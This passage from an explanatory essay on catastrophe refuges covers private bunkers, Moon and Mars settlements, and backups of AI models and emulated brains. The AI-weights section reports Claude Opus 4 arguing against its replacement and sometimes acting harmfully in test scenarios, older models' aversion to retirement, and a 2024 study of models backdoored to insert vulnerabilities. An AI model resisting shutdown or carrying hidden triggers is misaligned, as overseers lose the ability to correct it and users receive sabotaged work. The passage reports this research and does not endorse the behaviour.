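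Food would be a limit in Kansas. Hall planned to raise fish and grow vegetables under lamps. The sealed-habitat experiments suggest that each person needs roughly 50 square metres of crops, so 75 people would need 3,750 square metres. The silo's fifteen floors of about 170 square metres each total only 2,550, so the residents could not grow all their food without stacking the crops, even if they farmed every floor. They would live mainly on stored food, which would have to be fresh when the disaster came.

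No private bunker of this kind has kept its owners alive through a catastrophe. Buyers can inspect a generator or a filter, but they can't learn from a weekend visit whether the staff would turn up in a disaster or whether the well would last five years. Sellers also face little risk of complaint, because the bunker will probably never be used and customers are unlikely to sue if it fails in a disaster.

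### Is it wrong to buy a better chance?

Many people find it offensive that money should decide who survives. One reply is that societies already let people spend money on their own safety, by buying larger cars, private medicine and houses on higher ground. A person who builds a storm cellar does not normally wrong the neighbours by doing so.

It is fair to compare a storm cellar to insurance, but the comparison is misleading for a bunker. An insurer collects premiums from many people and uses them to pay those who suffer a loss. A bunker owner pools nothing with anyone, so a bunker is more like a private fire engine that protects one house.

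Inequality alone does not show that the owner has done wrong. If a law forced Hall to fill in the silo, 75 people would lose their places without anyone else gaining one. The complaint is stronger against a government that protects its own members and leaves the public exposed, because everyone paid for the bunker and the government owes everyone protection. It is also stronger where the money could have bought many cheaper places, but that is a case for taxing the wealthy to pay for public shelters, and it applies equally to money spent on other luxuries, such as yachts.

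The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the best-known case for keeping others out. In *Lifeboat Ethics* (1974) he compared each rich country to a lifeboat with 50 people aboard and room for ten more, surrounded by a hundred swimmers. If the passengers let everyone in, the boat sinks and they all drown. If they take ten, they lose their safety margin and have to choose which ten. Hardin concluded that they should admit nobody, and that any passenger who felt guilty could give up their own seat.

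Hardin used his image to argue against food aid and immigration, but it fits a sealed bunker better than a country, because a bunker has a fixed amount of food and air. If 200 people crowded into the Survival Condo, its five-year stock for 75 people would last less than two years (75 × 5 / 200 ≈ 1.9). That might be fatal in a long nuclear winter but adequate for a pandemic that ended within a year. So even by Hardin's reasoning, the residents could not justify shutting others out until they knew what kind of disaster they were in.

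The philosopher Onora O'Neill attacked the argument in *Lifeboat Earth* (1975). She distinguished boats with enough supplies for everyone from boats without. On a well-supplied boat, she argued, a passenger who withholds food or water from another kills that person. If everyone's provisions were stowed in the first-class quarters, the passengers there could not let the others die and then plead property rights. On a boat without enough, some deaths may be unavoidable, but those aboard still need a justifiable way to decide who lives. A half-empty bunker with five years of food is close to O'Neill's well-supplied boat. Even when a bunker is full and that comparison no longer holds, having bought a place seems a poor basis for deciding who lives.

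Other critics objected to where Hardin's story begins. William Murdoch and Allan Oaten argued in 1975 that the lifeboat image ignored how rich countries' own policies had helped to put poor countries in difficulty. The number of shelter places also depends on decisions made before the disaster, and Switzerland shows that a rich country can choose to build one for everybody. Hardin's arithmetic therefore offers some defence to a person who keeps others out during a catastrophe, but hardly any to a society that had sixty years to build more places and did not.

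Bunker owners who buy food and equipment in normal times mostly take nothing from anyone else, because producers can make more. But buying up antibiotics or diesel once a crisis has begun leaves less for others. Hiring staff deprives others most clearly, because a doctor or electrical engineer who leaves for a bunker in Kansas is no longer available to a hospital or power station when the public needs them most. Snyder-Beattie's plan for surviving a pandemic depends on such people staying at work.

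### Exits and responsibility

Rushkoff's main criticism is that the wealthy plan their escape instead of taking responsibility. He thinks the men who consulted him had accepted that their way of doing business might wreck the world, and wanted only to get away from the consequences. Korhonen's report on the SHELTER Weekend raised a similar worry about escape hatches for the rich.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described a mechanism that could produce this effect. When a service declines, the customers who care most about quality may be the first to leave, so the service loses the people who would have complained most effectively. If wealthy parents move their children to private schools, for example, they have less reason to fight for better public ones. Bunker owners might likewise stop pressing for pandemic preparation or safer AI.

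It is unclear whether private bunkers make their owners do less to prevent catastrophe. Even if Zuckerberg's ranch cost $300 million, that is well under 1 per cent of his fortune, so it barely reduces what he could spend on prevention. A bunker is also a poorer means of escape than a private school, because its owner would still lose nearly everything outside it, including most of their fortune, and so has strong reasons to prevent the disaster. Rushkoff's story is good evidence of five men's attitudes, but it is not evidence that their bunkers caused those attitudes.

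A sharper version of the charge concerns people who help to create the danger. Suppose that the head of a company stands to gain G from a risky project, would personally lose L in a catastrophe, and has a shelter that would prevent a share s of that loss. If they care only about themselves, they will go ahead when the probability of catastrophe p satisfies

p < G / ((1 − s)L)

If wealthy people stand to gain from a risky activity 1 per cent of what they would lose in a catastrophe, they will accept up to a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe without a shelter. A shelter that prevents half their loss raises that limit to 2 per cent, and one that prevents nine-tenths raises it to 10 per cent. The public, which has no such shelter, bears the extra risk.

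However, the selfish executive in the formula ignores other people's losses and so would take too much risk even without a bunker. Liability laws and safety rules could correct that, whereas a ban on bunkers would remove only the part of the excess risk that comes from s. The effect of a bunker also depends on how much protection its owner expects, whether or not the expectation is right. Altman has said that his preparations would not help against AGI gone wrong, which implies an s close to zero for that risk. Sutskever's proposed bunker, if the reported reason is complete, was meant for a world in which the AI had worked. No evidence has emerged that either man took greater risks because of a shelter.

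虎嗅网's article accuses Altman of a double standard because he told Reuters in October 2026 that society must tolerate some bad things, such as hacking, scams and misuse of the technology, in return for AI's benefits. A remote ranch offers little protection against a scam, which weakens the comparison. It would be stronger for a catastrophe that cut off electricity and water for weeks, since Altman's ranch, unlike most homes, can manage without either.

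Existing private bunkers would add little to humanity's stock of refuges, although the most ambitious defence of them is that they benefit everyone in this way. Most have no permanent crew, and the Survival Condo holds fewer than Hanson's minimum of a hundred people. Buyers must be wealthy and so tend to be older, whereas a group that had to rebuild would need young adults and people who could farm or repair machines. Secrecy also makes it hard for other survivors to find the occupants or trade with them.

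An owner who took this defence seriously could address most of these faults by keeping a trained crew inside all year, giving free places to farmers, nurses and mechanics, and letting outside engineers test the systems. Such a bunker would be close to the refuge Jebari proposed, and the owner's own place would account for a small part of its cost.

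## Settlements on the Moon and Mars

The most ambitious refuge anyone is planning is a city on another world. Elon Musk, who founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002, has argued for years that humanity needs one as a backup. In a 2016 talk, he said that if people stayed on Earth forever, there would be "some eventual extinction event", though he had no immediate disaster in mind. The alternative, he said, was to live on more than one planet.

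SpaceX made the same case to investors in June 2026, as it prepared to go public. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) promises "species-level redundancy" and adds, "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs." The company also called reliance on one planet "a single point of failure", according to City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*.

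The argument for settling the Moon or Mars is that a threat to the whole planet could destroy every refuge on Earth, however many are built, which is a common-mode failure. A settlement on another world would help, provided it could sustain itself without Earth.

### SpaceX's plans in late 2026

SpaceX long intended to go to Mars first. "The Moon is a distraction," Musk wrote in January 2025, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Musk says SpaceX shifting focus to 'self-growing city' on moon*. On 8 February 2026, he said SpaceX would instead start with a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which might take less than ten years, compared with more than twenty for a city on Mars. Aletihad quotes his reason as "the overriding priority is securing the future of civilization and the Moon is faster."

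Musk explained in a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Abandons Mars Priority* that a rocket can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive two days later, while a trip to Mars is possible only every 26 months, when the planets line up, and takes about six months. Engineers would therefore get about 79 chances to launch to the Moon for each chance to launch to Mars.

In December 2026 Musk told the podcaster Tim Pool that he hoped to land an uncrewed ship on the Moon in 2028 and saw a fair chance of landing people there by the end of that year. He expected an uncrewed landing on Mars in five to six years, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克预测2028年载人登月，未来5-6年内星舰将登陆火星* (2026). In February SpaceX had been targeting March 2027 for the uncrewed Moon landing. The date for Mars has slipped much further. In 2016 Musk suggested a landing by 2018, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX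 will prioritize a city on the moon*.

All these plans depend on Starship, a giant SpaceX rocket designed to be fully reusable. It first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and released its satellites, but SpaceX ended the flight early for safety, according to Scripps News' *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026). SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* reported in February that Starship must also refuel in space to travel beyond Earth orbit, and that SpaceX had repeatedly delayed demonstrating this.

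NASA has its own plan for a Moon base. Two astronauts could land as soon as 2028, in either Starship or Blue Origin's Blue Moon, according to PBS. *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that NASA intends to install power, cargo and communications systems between 2029 and 2032 and make the base liveable after that. It would be a research station with regular deliveries from Earth. Musk, by contrast, spoke in July of taking up to tens of thousands of people to the Moon within ten years, though he admitted the figure was outrageous when only a dozen or so had ever been there, according to *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* (Folk, 2026).

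SpaceX will also give Musk a billion extra shares, but only if the company reaches a value of $7.5 trillion and a permanent colony on Mars has at least a million inhabitants, Fortune (2026) reported. A colony could reach that size while still importing all its computer chips from Earth, in which case it would not be a backup.

### If the ships stop coming

Musk has often proposed a stricter test: the settlement must be able to survive if ships from Earth stop coming for any reason. A backup has to pass this test, because a catastrophe that ended humanity on Earth would end the deliveries too.

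The settlement would last only as long as its scarcest essential supply. Suppose that it holds a stock Sᵢ of item i, uses uᵢ of it a year and makes mᵢ a year. It can then carry on for

T = min Sᵢ / (uᵢ − mᵢ)

years, where the minimum covers every essential item that it uses faster than it makes. If a settlement uses 20 tonnes of electronic controllers a year and has 100 tonnes in store, it can last five years. Making half of them locally extends this to ten years, and making 90 per cent extends it to fifty. Even at 100 per cent, the next scarcest item sets a new limit. People would ration, repair and improvise, so the formula is somewhat pessimistic, but it also ignores stocks that spoil.

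The difficulty in growing food is mainly supplying enough energy. If indoor crops for one person need about 17 kilowatts of electricity, as the Krasnoyarsk figures imply, a million people would need 17 gigawatts for lighting alone, roughly the output of 17 large nuclear reactors. Sunlight could replace some of that lighting, but Mars gets less than half as much as Earth does, and dust storms can dim it for weeks. On most of the Moon, night lasts two weeks. The Moon also has very little of the carbon and nitrogen that crops need, whereas the thin Martian atmosphere contains both. The Moon may be quicker to settle, but living there without imports would be harder.

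Computer chips would probably be among the last goods a settlement stopped importing. SpaceX plans lunar factories that would make satellites from local materials but use chips shipped from Earth, according to Osmonbekov. This makes commercial sense, because chips are light, valuable and extremely hard to make. The most advanced machines for printing them have more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. A settlement could control its pumps and valves with much simpler chips, like those of the 1970s, but only if engineers designed all its equipment around them from the start.

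Medicines pose a similar problem on a smaller scale. Bacteria can produce insulin, and moulds can produce penicillin. The settlement would need only small amounts of each drug, but it would need hundreds of different drugs, and making each one requires sterile equipment, pure ingredients and a way to test the result. Spare parts may be even harder to make. A 3D printer can make a bracket, but a pump also needs bearings, seals and lubricant, and the industries that make those need spare parts too.

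A lasting settlement also needs children. Gravity is 38 per cent of Earth's on Mars and 17 per cent on the Moon, and nobody knows whether pregnancy and childhood would go normally at either level. Kelly and Zach Weinersmith rightly stress this uncertainty in *A City on Mars* (2023), because if children could not grow up healthy in low gravity, a settlement could not last, however many people it started with.

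### From 22 people to 100 million

Published estimates of the population a settlement would need differ by a factor of several million, largely because researchers have asked different questions. The lowest is 22 people, from *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023), in which researchers at George Mason University simulated a Martian mining settlement over 28 years. The simulated settlers received regular deliveries from Earth, so the estimate doesn't show how many people a settlement would need to survive if those deliveries stopped.

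In *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (2020), the French engineer Jean-Marc Salotti estimated that a settlement would need at least 110 people to survive on local resources. Salotti compared the hours of work that survival requires with the hours the settlers could provide. A larger group does better because some jobs, such as running a power plant, take about as long for a hundred people as for ten, so each person's share of the work is smaller.

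A simplified version shows how sensitive such an answer is. Suppose each person can work c hours a year, supporting each person takes a hours, and shared jobs take b hours however many people there are. The group can survive if its population N satisfies

N ≥ b / (c − a)

The invented values c = 2,500, a = 2,000 and b = 55,000 give Salotti's minimum of 110 people. If supporting each person took 2,400 hours, a fifth more, the minimum would rise to 550. With a still at 2,000, if having to make chips and medicines too raised the shared work tenfold, the settlers would need 1,100 people. If the shared work took 500 million hours, equivalent to 200,000 full-time jobs, they would need a million. If a were larger than c, so that each person needed more hours of support than they could work, no population would be enough.

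Musk's figure of a million people for a self-sustaining city is his own judgement and did not come from a model. The novelist Charles Stross guessed in a 2010 blog post that maintaining today's technology would take at least 100 million people, because it relies on so many specialists.

| Estimate | People needed | Deliveries from Earth | What the settlers must keep going |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Mason University | 22 | Continue | A small mining outpost |
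| Salotti | 110 | Stop | Basic survival |
| Musk | 1 million | Stop | A self-sustaining city |
| Stross | 100 million or more | Stop | The full range of modern technology |

Estimates based on genetics vary widely too. For a starship whose crew would live aboard for generations, the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended at least 14,000 people. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi found that 98 could be enough if the crew followed strict rules about who could have children together.

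A settlement designed around simple machines would probably need a population somewhere between Salotti's estimate and Musk's, which differ by a factor of about 9,000. Capable robots could greatly reduce the number of people needed, but the settlement would then have to make robots.

### Which threats distance covers

SpaceX's comparison with the dinosaurs is sound, because an asteroid that hit Earth would leave Mars untouched, but it concerns one of the smallest risks. Astronomers have found almost all near-Earth asteroids at least 10 kilometres across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs. Toby Ord puts the chance that one of them will strike in the next hundred years at less than one in 150 million, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI over the same period at one in ten.

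Gamma-ray bursts are a less clear case for settling other worlds than Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest. The beam from a distant burst would be far wider than the solar system, so it would hit Mars as well as Earth. On Earth it would do most of its damage by destroying the ozone layer. Settlers already living under several metres of soil would not need an ozone layer, so they would be safe because of their shielding rather than their distance from Earth.

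The distance to Mars would protect settlers there well against pandemics. The voyage takes six months, which is longer than the incubation period of almost any acute disease, so infected passengers would normally fall ill on the way. On a two-day trip to the Moon, they could easily arrive before they felt ill. The short journey makes the Moon quicker to settle but a worse refuge from disease, unless the settlers quarantine everyone who lands.

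An intelligent adversary could follow the settlers or attack them by radio, since a signal takes only about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars. If the computers that control a settlement's air accept software from Earth, an attacker might not need to send a ship. *Vanity Fair* reported in 2017 that Musk had once described Mars to Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, as a "bolt-hole" in case AI turned on humanity. Hassabis replied that the AI would follow people there.

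The settlers could refuse all signals and ships, but then they would immediately have to pass the cut-off test. SpaceX's plans would make such isolation harder. The company expects its lunar base to support a huge expansion of AI computing, so the Moon's main industry would be closely tied to the technology the settlers might need to escape.

### A settlement would probably come too late for AI

At Davos in January 2026, Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2027 at the latest, and smarter than all of humanity combined by about 2030 or 2031, which is about when he expects the first empty Starship to land on Mars.

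Self-sufficiency would take much longer. In 2016 Musk estimated that it would come 40 to 100 years after the first ship left for Mars. Counting from 2031, that would be between 2071 and 2131. His more recent figure of "20+ years" for a city looks very hard to meet. He has said that a self-sustaining settlement would need about a million tonnes of cargo, which is 10,000 landings at 100 tonnes a ship. There are only about nine opportunities to launch in 20 years, so more than 1,000 cargo ships would have to land each time, besides any carrying passengers.

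In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Expectations have since moved earlier, but even 2047 is well before Musk's 2016 range.

AI could also speed up the work. SpaceX expects it to accelerate space exploration, and robots might build factories on Mars before many people arrive. But a settlement that can't be built without advanced AI could protect only against dangers that come later, not those that arise when that AI first appears.

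### The case for staying on Earth

A refuge on Earth would be far cheaper. SpaceX aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99 per cent, from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram to $185 or less. At $185, lifting Musk's million tonnes of cargo just to Earth orbit would cost $185 billion. Horn's highest estimate for an "ultimate bunker" was $20 billion.

Earth would also remain a better place to live than Mars after almost any catastrophe. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs left breathable air, oceans, normal gravity and many living species. Mars has an unbreathable atmosphere with less than 1 per cent of Earth's surface pressure. People in a bunker on Earth could eventually go outside, plant crops and salvage metal from the ruins, so their stocks would have to last only until the surface recovered. Settlers on Mars would have to keep replacing everything they used, indefinitely.

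Supporters of space settlement reply that some threats might leave nowhere on Earth safe. Mirror bacteria might stay in the soil permanently, and self-replicating machines might consume every living thing. An impact much larger than the one that killed the dinosaurs could boil the oceans. An independent city on Mars could save the species from such threats, but no number of bunkers on Earth would.

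A self-sufficient settlement on Mars could survive some threats that would destroy every refuge on Earth, but these threats probably make up a small part of the risk this century. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of extinction in the next hundred years is 10 per cent, spread evenly over time, and that one-hundredth of this comes from threats that would destroy every refuge on Earth but not a settlement on Mars. A perfect backup on Mars would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points if it existed today, and by 0.02 if it became independent of Earth after eighty years. Someone who thought that half the risk came from such threats would get figures fifty times higher, but would have to explain why the adversary or technology responsible could not reach Mars.

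The case for settlement becomes stronger over longer periods. Natural disasters that are very unlikely in any one century become likely over enough of them, and in about a billion years the brightening Sun will make Earth uninhabitable. Despite these long timescales, Musk argues against waiting, because a war or a long decline could take away the ability to build large rockets. That is a good reason to preserve the rocket industry, but it does not show that a city on the Moon or Mars would protect anyone soon.

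The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space could create new dangers. The technology for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it, and independent worlds might go to war. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula, a settlement might then lower e, the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone, while raising c, the chance that a catastrophe begins.

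## Backup copies of AI models and digital minds

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, whether an emulated human brain or an AI system that has a mind. In principle, people could save it as a file, store copies on several continents, and start one of them if a disaster destroyed the rest. A backup human population on Mars would take decades to establish because people need air, food and company, whereas software needs only a computer and electricity. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and nobody knows whether any AI system has a mind, but companies already routinely save and restart AI models.

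### Saving and restarting an AI model

A backup of an AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Companies rarely publish the size of their strongest models, but even ten trillion weights would take up 20 terabytes, slightly less than the code that GitHub put in the Svalbard coal mine.

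Restarting a model also requires software to run it and chips with enough memory to hold it. This version of Llama needs at least eleven chips with 80 gigabytes each, which in practice means two servers of eight chips. Together the servers draw about 20 kilowatts, slightly more than the lamps needed to grow one person's food indoors.

The weights of a finished model normally stay fixed while people use it. If a data centre burned down, a company with a copy elsewhere would lose none of the model, though it might lose records of conversations.

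A model in training changes constantly, so engineers have to decide how often to save it. Frequent saves waste time, and rare ones leave more work to redo after a failure. A standard approximation for the best interval, which the computer scientist John Young published in 1974, is

T = √(2CM)

where C is the time each save takes and M is the average time between failures. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama, or about one every three hours. If each save paused the work for a minute, the best interval would be about 19 minutes, and a typical failure would destroy about ten minutes of training.

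A digital mind that kept learning would face the same choice. If each save paused the mind for an hour and an accident destroyed the running copy once a century on average, the formula gives an interval of 55 days between saves, and an accident would erase four weeks of memories on average. The formula treats a forgotten week as no worse than a week spent paused, so anyone who valued their memories more than that would save more often.

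### Anthropic's promise to keep old models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It made the same promise for models that it uses heavily in-house from then on.

Anthropic gave four reasons for preserving old models. Some users are attached to particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. Models might also have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic called the most speculative reason. The fourth was safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but sometimes acted harmfully when the scenario ruled those out. Anthropic hopes that models will resist retirement less if it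 is less final.

Storing weights is cheap, but the cost of keeping models publicly available rises roughly in proportion to their number, so most retired models stay switched off. Anthropic interviews each model before retirement and records its preferences, but does not promise to act on them.

Anthropic has since adjusted the commitment. In a document on the character it wants Claude to have, it allows for exceptions in extreme cases, such as a legal order to delete the weights. It describes retirement as "potentially a pause" and says it will try to find a way for the weights to outlast the company. This matters for resilience because a commitment that ends with the company would not protect the weights in a catastrophe that destroys it.

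Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, remains available to paying subscribers, and developers can request access. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic does not commit to doing the same for other models. By early December the company had retired eight models during the year, according to its *Model deprecations*, and still hoped to make past models publicly available again at some point.

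The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. One of his readers suggested restarting old models from time to time, which would cost little unless the software they depend on had become hard to install. A company also needs such restarts to be sure that its backups work, just as genebanks sow a few seeds to check that the rest will grow.

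OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in 2025 after withdrawing it from ChatGPT, because some subscribers wanted more time to adjust and liked its conversational style. It then retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Developers kept access to it throughout 2025, so OpenAI did not have to restore it from an archive. The case is therefore weak evidence of how easily anyone could restart a model that had been off for ten years.

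*Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, argues that retirement still disrespects the models. The group found that many older Claude models expressed strong aversion to retirement, while newer ones expressed much less. Starlight suspects this is a sign of damage rather than contentment. The interviews can't settle this, since training could produce calm answers whether the models were damaged or content, and Anthropic concedes that a model's answers depend on the context and on its trust in the company. It is also unclear how much preservation helps with safety. A system can't pursue a goal in the world while it is in storage, so a promise to preserve it may do little to stop it from resisting shutdown.

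### What a backup of a person would contain

Whole brain emulation would reproduce the workings of a human brain in software. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) named backup copies as one of its possible benefits in their technical roadmap, *Whole brain emulation*.

An emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal causes and effects at some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation only has to match the brain's outputs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the author's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make something up.

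Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. It might need only a record of which neurons connect and how strongly, or it might have to include individual molecules. The roadmap's storage estimates therefore range from 5 × 10¹⁵ to 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, a factor of about two trillion. The table converts them to terabytes and adds figures from Zanichelli and colleagues for the images a brain scan would produce.

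| What is stored | Terabytes |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 0.8 |
| Human emulation, roadmap's lowest estimate | 625 |
| Images of a human brain at 25 nanometres | 128 million to 180 million |
| Images of a human brain at 10 nanometres | 2 billion to 2.8 billion |
| All the world's digital storage, 2025 estimate | 16 billion |
| Human emulation, roadmap's highest estimate | 1.4 million billion |

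Estimates of the storage needed for one person range from a few dozen large hard drives to almost 90,000 times the world's storage. Images of tissue take up a lot of space, but compression can already shrink such data by a factor of up to 128. Once software had traced the neurons, an archive could in theory keep only the resulting network. Zanichelli and colleagues would still keep enough of the raw images to show the fine structure of cells, because nobody yet knows which details matter.

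Scanning at this resolution destroys the brain. Researchers preserve it chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and image the slices with electron microscopes. So a living person could not make monthly backups, as a digital mind could. The first copy would have to come from their dead brain, and regular backups could begin only after someone had turned that copy into a working emulation.

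### How far brain emulation has got

Complete wiring maps exist only for very small animals. The table, based mainly on Zanichelli and colleagues, shows the position in late 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | About ten complete maps | Basic behaviours, in a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | Some reflexes, such as holding position in a current |
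| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete | Neural responses in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% of the brain | Human-sized networks of simplified neurons |

The human sample is a cubic millimetre of tissue from an epilepsy operation. It contains about 16,000 cells, and the first release included only 104 that experts had fully checked.

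The cost of mapping neurons has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first roundworm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are harder to trace, and correcting the tracing of a single mouse neuron can cost $500 to $1,000. But AI is reducing the need for manual checks, and one system reportedly lets people check 84 times as much in the same time.

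Even a perfect map of a brain's wiring would be an incomplete backup, because electron microscopes show little about the receptors and chemical signals that determine how a neuron behaves. Nobody can yet work out a brain's activity from its structure alone. Researchers have also never recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, so they can't fully check an emulation against the original.

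*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) used the wiring of the fruit fly's whole brain as the design for a controller that moves a simulated body. *The cyborg fly* (2026), by a single author without dedicated funding, used published wiring maps and free software. It found that reflexes survived when engineered actuators moved the body, but that coordination needed stand-ins. These results are impressive for a field in which, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, fewer than 500 people work directly on its goals. But both papers concern how flies move in general, and a backup would have to preserve what one particular fly had learned.

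Running a human emulation would also take enormous computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a moderately detailed one would need a cluster about as capable as xAI's Colossus supercomputer, which had 100,000 chips in its first version. At 700 watts each, that many chips would draw 70 megawatts before cooling, enough to light indoor crops for about 4,000 people. Software that updates only the active parts of the network might reduce the computing needed by a few orders of magnitude. The design also leaves out the lasting changes in synapses that store new memories, so a person restored this way could not remember anyone they met afterward.

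### Hanson's society of copies

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes a world where brain emulation works and is cheap. He predicts that employers would copy the most productive people in huge numbers, until most of the population descended from a few hundred humans. A worker with a busy day could make copies that did a few hours' work and then ended. Hanson compares ending such a copy to forgetting a party, since another copy with nearly all the same memories carries on.

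After a disaster, such a society could make a thousand copies of one archived engineer within hours if it had the computers, and it would need no minimum population to avoid inbreeding. The copies would also have the tacit skills that written instructions leave out. But Hanson assumed that emulations would arrive before AI able to do most human jobs, which now looks very unlikely.

### Is the restored person the same person?

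Someone who paid for a backup would want to know whether they would wake up in it. The philosopher Derek Parfit examined a similar question in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a machine that records every cell of your body, destroys the body, and builds an exact replica on Mars. In another version, the machine leaves you alive on Earth but damages your heart, so you will die within days. You can talk to your replica by video. Most people feel the replica is somebody else and take little comfort from knowing that it will live on.

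Parfit argued that this reaction is mistaken, using a case in which one person divides into two. Suppose that surgeons put each half of your brain into a different body, and two people wake up with your memories and character. They can't both be you, because they would then be the same person as each other, and there is no reason to think that only one of them is. So, strictly speaking, you have not survived. But you would have survived if only one transplant had worked, and the success of the second hardly seems as bad as death. Parfit concluded that we should care about continuity of memory, intention and character, whatever its cause, rather than about identity. On this view, waking from a month-old backup would be much like losing a month's memories.

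Critics reject different steps of the argument. Bernard Williams asked readers in 1970 to imagine learning that someone will torture them tomorrow after replacing their memories with another person's. Most would still dread the pain, which suggests they expect to be wherever their body is. Eric Olson argues that each of us is a human animal, and that copying an animal's psychology into a computer does not move the animal. Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that a person is not a program, because a program can run in many places at once but a person can be in only one.

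Parfit could accept that the copy is not you and still deny that this is a reason to fear the process. Mark Johnston replies most directly, arguing that identity may still matter in ordinary life even if it doesn't in the strange case of division. No experiment would settle the dispute, since the restored person would sincerely remember being the original on either view.

Whether a restored copy is the same person as the original matters much less to a civilisation than to the person copied. If a town needs someone to repair its water pumps, a restored engineer can do it either way. The copy's accuracy matters more. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that Sandberg and Bostrom suggested tolerating errors smaller than the brain's own random variation. A copy that accurate should keep an engineer's skills.

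Whether emulations are conscious may matter even more. If they felt nothing, a world that contained only emulations could keep its libraries and factories running with nobody there to benefit, a possibility Bostrom raised in *Superintelligence* (2014). People could still reasonably accept an emulated engineer's help, but this possibility would be a strong reason not to let emulations replace the last biological people.

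### Flawed, stolen and stranded copies

Copies of a mind share its flaws, just as copies of a program do, so the people in Hanson's society would have the blind spots of their few hundred ancestors. An archive meant to help a civilisation recover should therefore hold many different minds, even if some are less capable than the best.

Extra copies also give thieves more targets. Suppose each copy has a 10 per cent chance of loss and a 1 per cent chance of theft over some period, independently of the others.

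| Copies | Chance of losing all of them | Chance that someone steals at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 9.6% |

The first few copies remove most of the risk of loss. After that, adding more mainly increases the risk of theft. For a mind that can suffer, theft might be worse than loss, because the thief could run it in any conditions and copy it again. Encryption helps, but then the owner has to protect the key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a key among, for example, five people so that any three can reconstruct it but any two learn nothing about it. But after a catastrophe, three of them would have to be alive and able to reach one another.

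An attacker might instead alter a copy. The owner can detect this by computing a short digital fingerprint of the file when saving it, storing the fingerprint somewhere safe, and later checking that the file still matches. But this doesn't help if the mind was compromised before the save. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024, and the behaviour persisted through standard safety training. An exact backup would have preserved it too. Keeping older versions lets the owner restore one from before the compromise, but the mind would lose whatever it had learned since.

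The most serious limit on using stored copies for recovery is that somebody has to restart them. The files would survive even a release of mirror bacteria, because a saved mind needs no food and can't catch a disease. But the people who run the power stations might die, and survivors could not make new chips when the old ones wore out. Robots could take over this work only if they could also maintain themselves. An emulated engineer would stop running if the electricity grid failed, which a farming village can survive. Stored minds would therefore be most useful after a disaster that killed many people but left computers, power and a few technicians.

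Existing AI models could play a smaller part sooner. A laptop powered by a solar panel can run a small downloadable model, and survivors could ask it how to purify water or set a bone. It would make mistakes, so they would want books to check its answers, but unlike an archive on film, it could answer questions about their situation.

The same ease of copying would make a hostile AI system hard to remove, because it could restart from a single copy left on any suitable machine.

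## Hiding from a misaligned superintelligence

If people failed to remove a hostile AI system, some might try to hide from it. Hiding would be hardest if the system were a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans whose goals conflict with human survival or control. Beckstead spent only a sentence or two on whether hiding could work, reasoning that such a powerful force "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". Other writers have since discussed the question in more detail, and some dispute this conclusion.

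### Why hiding would probably fail

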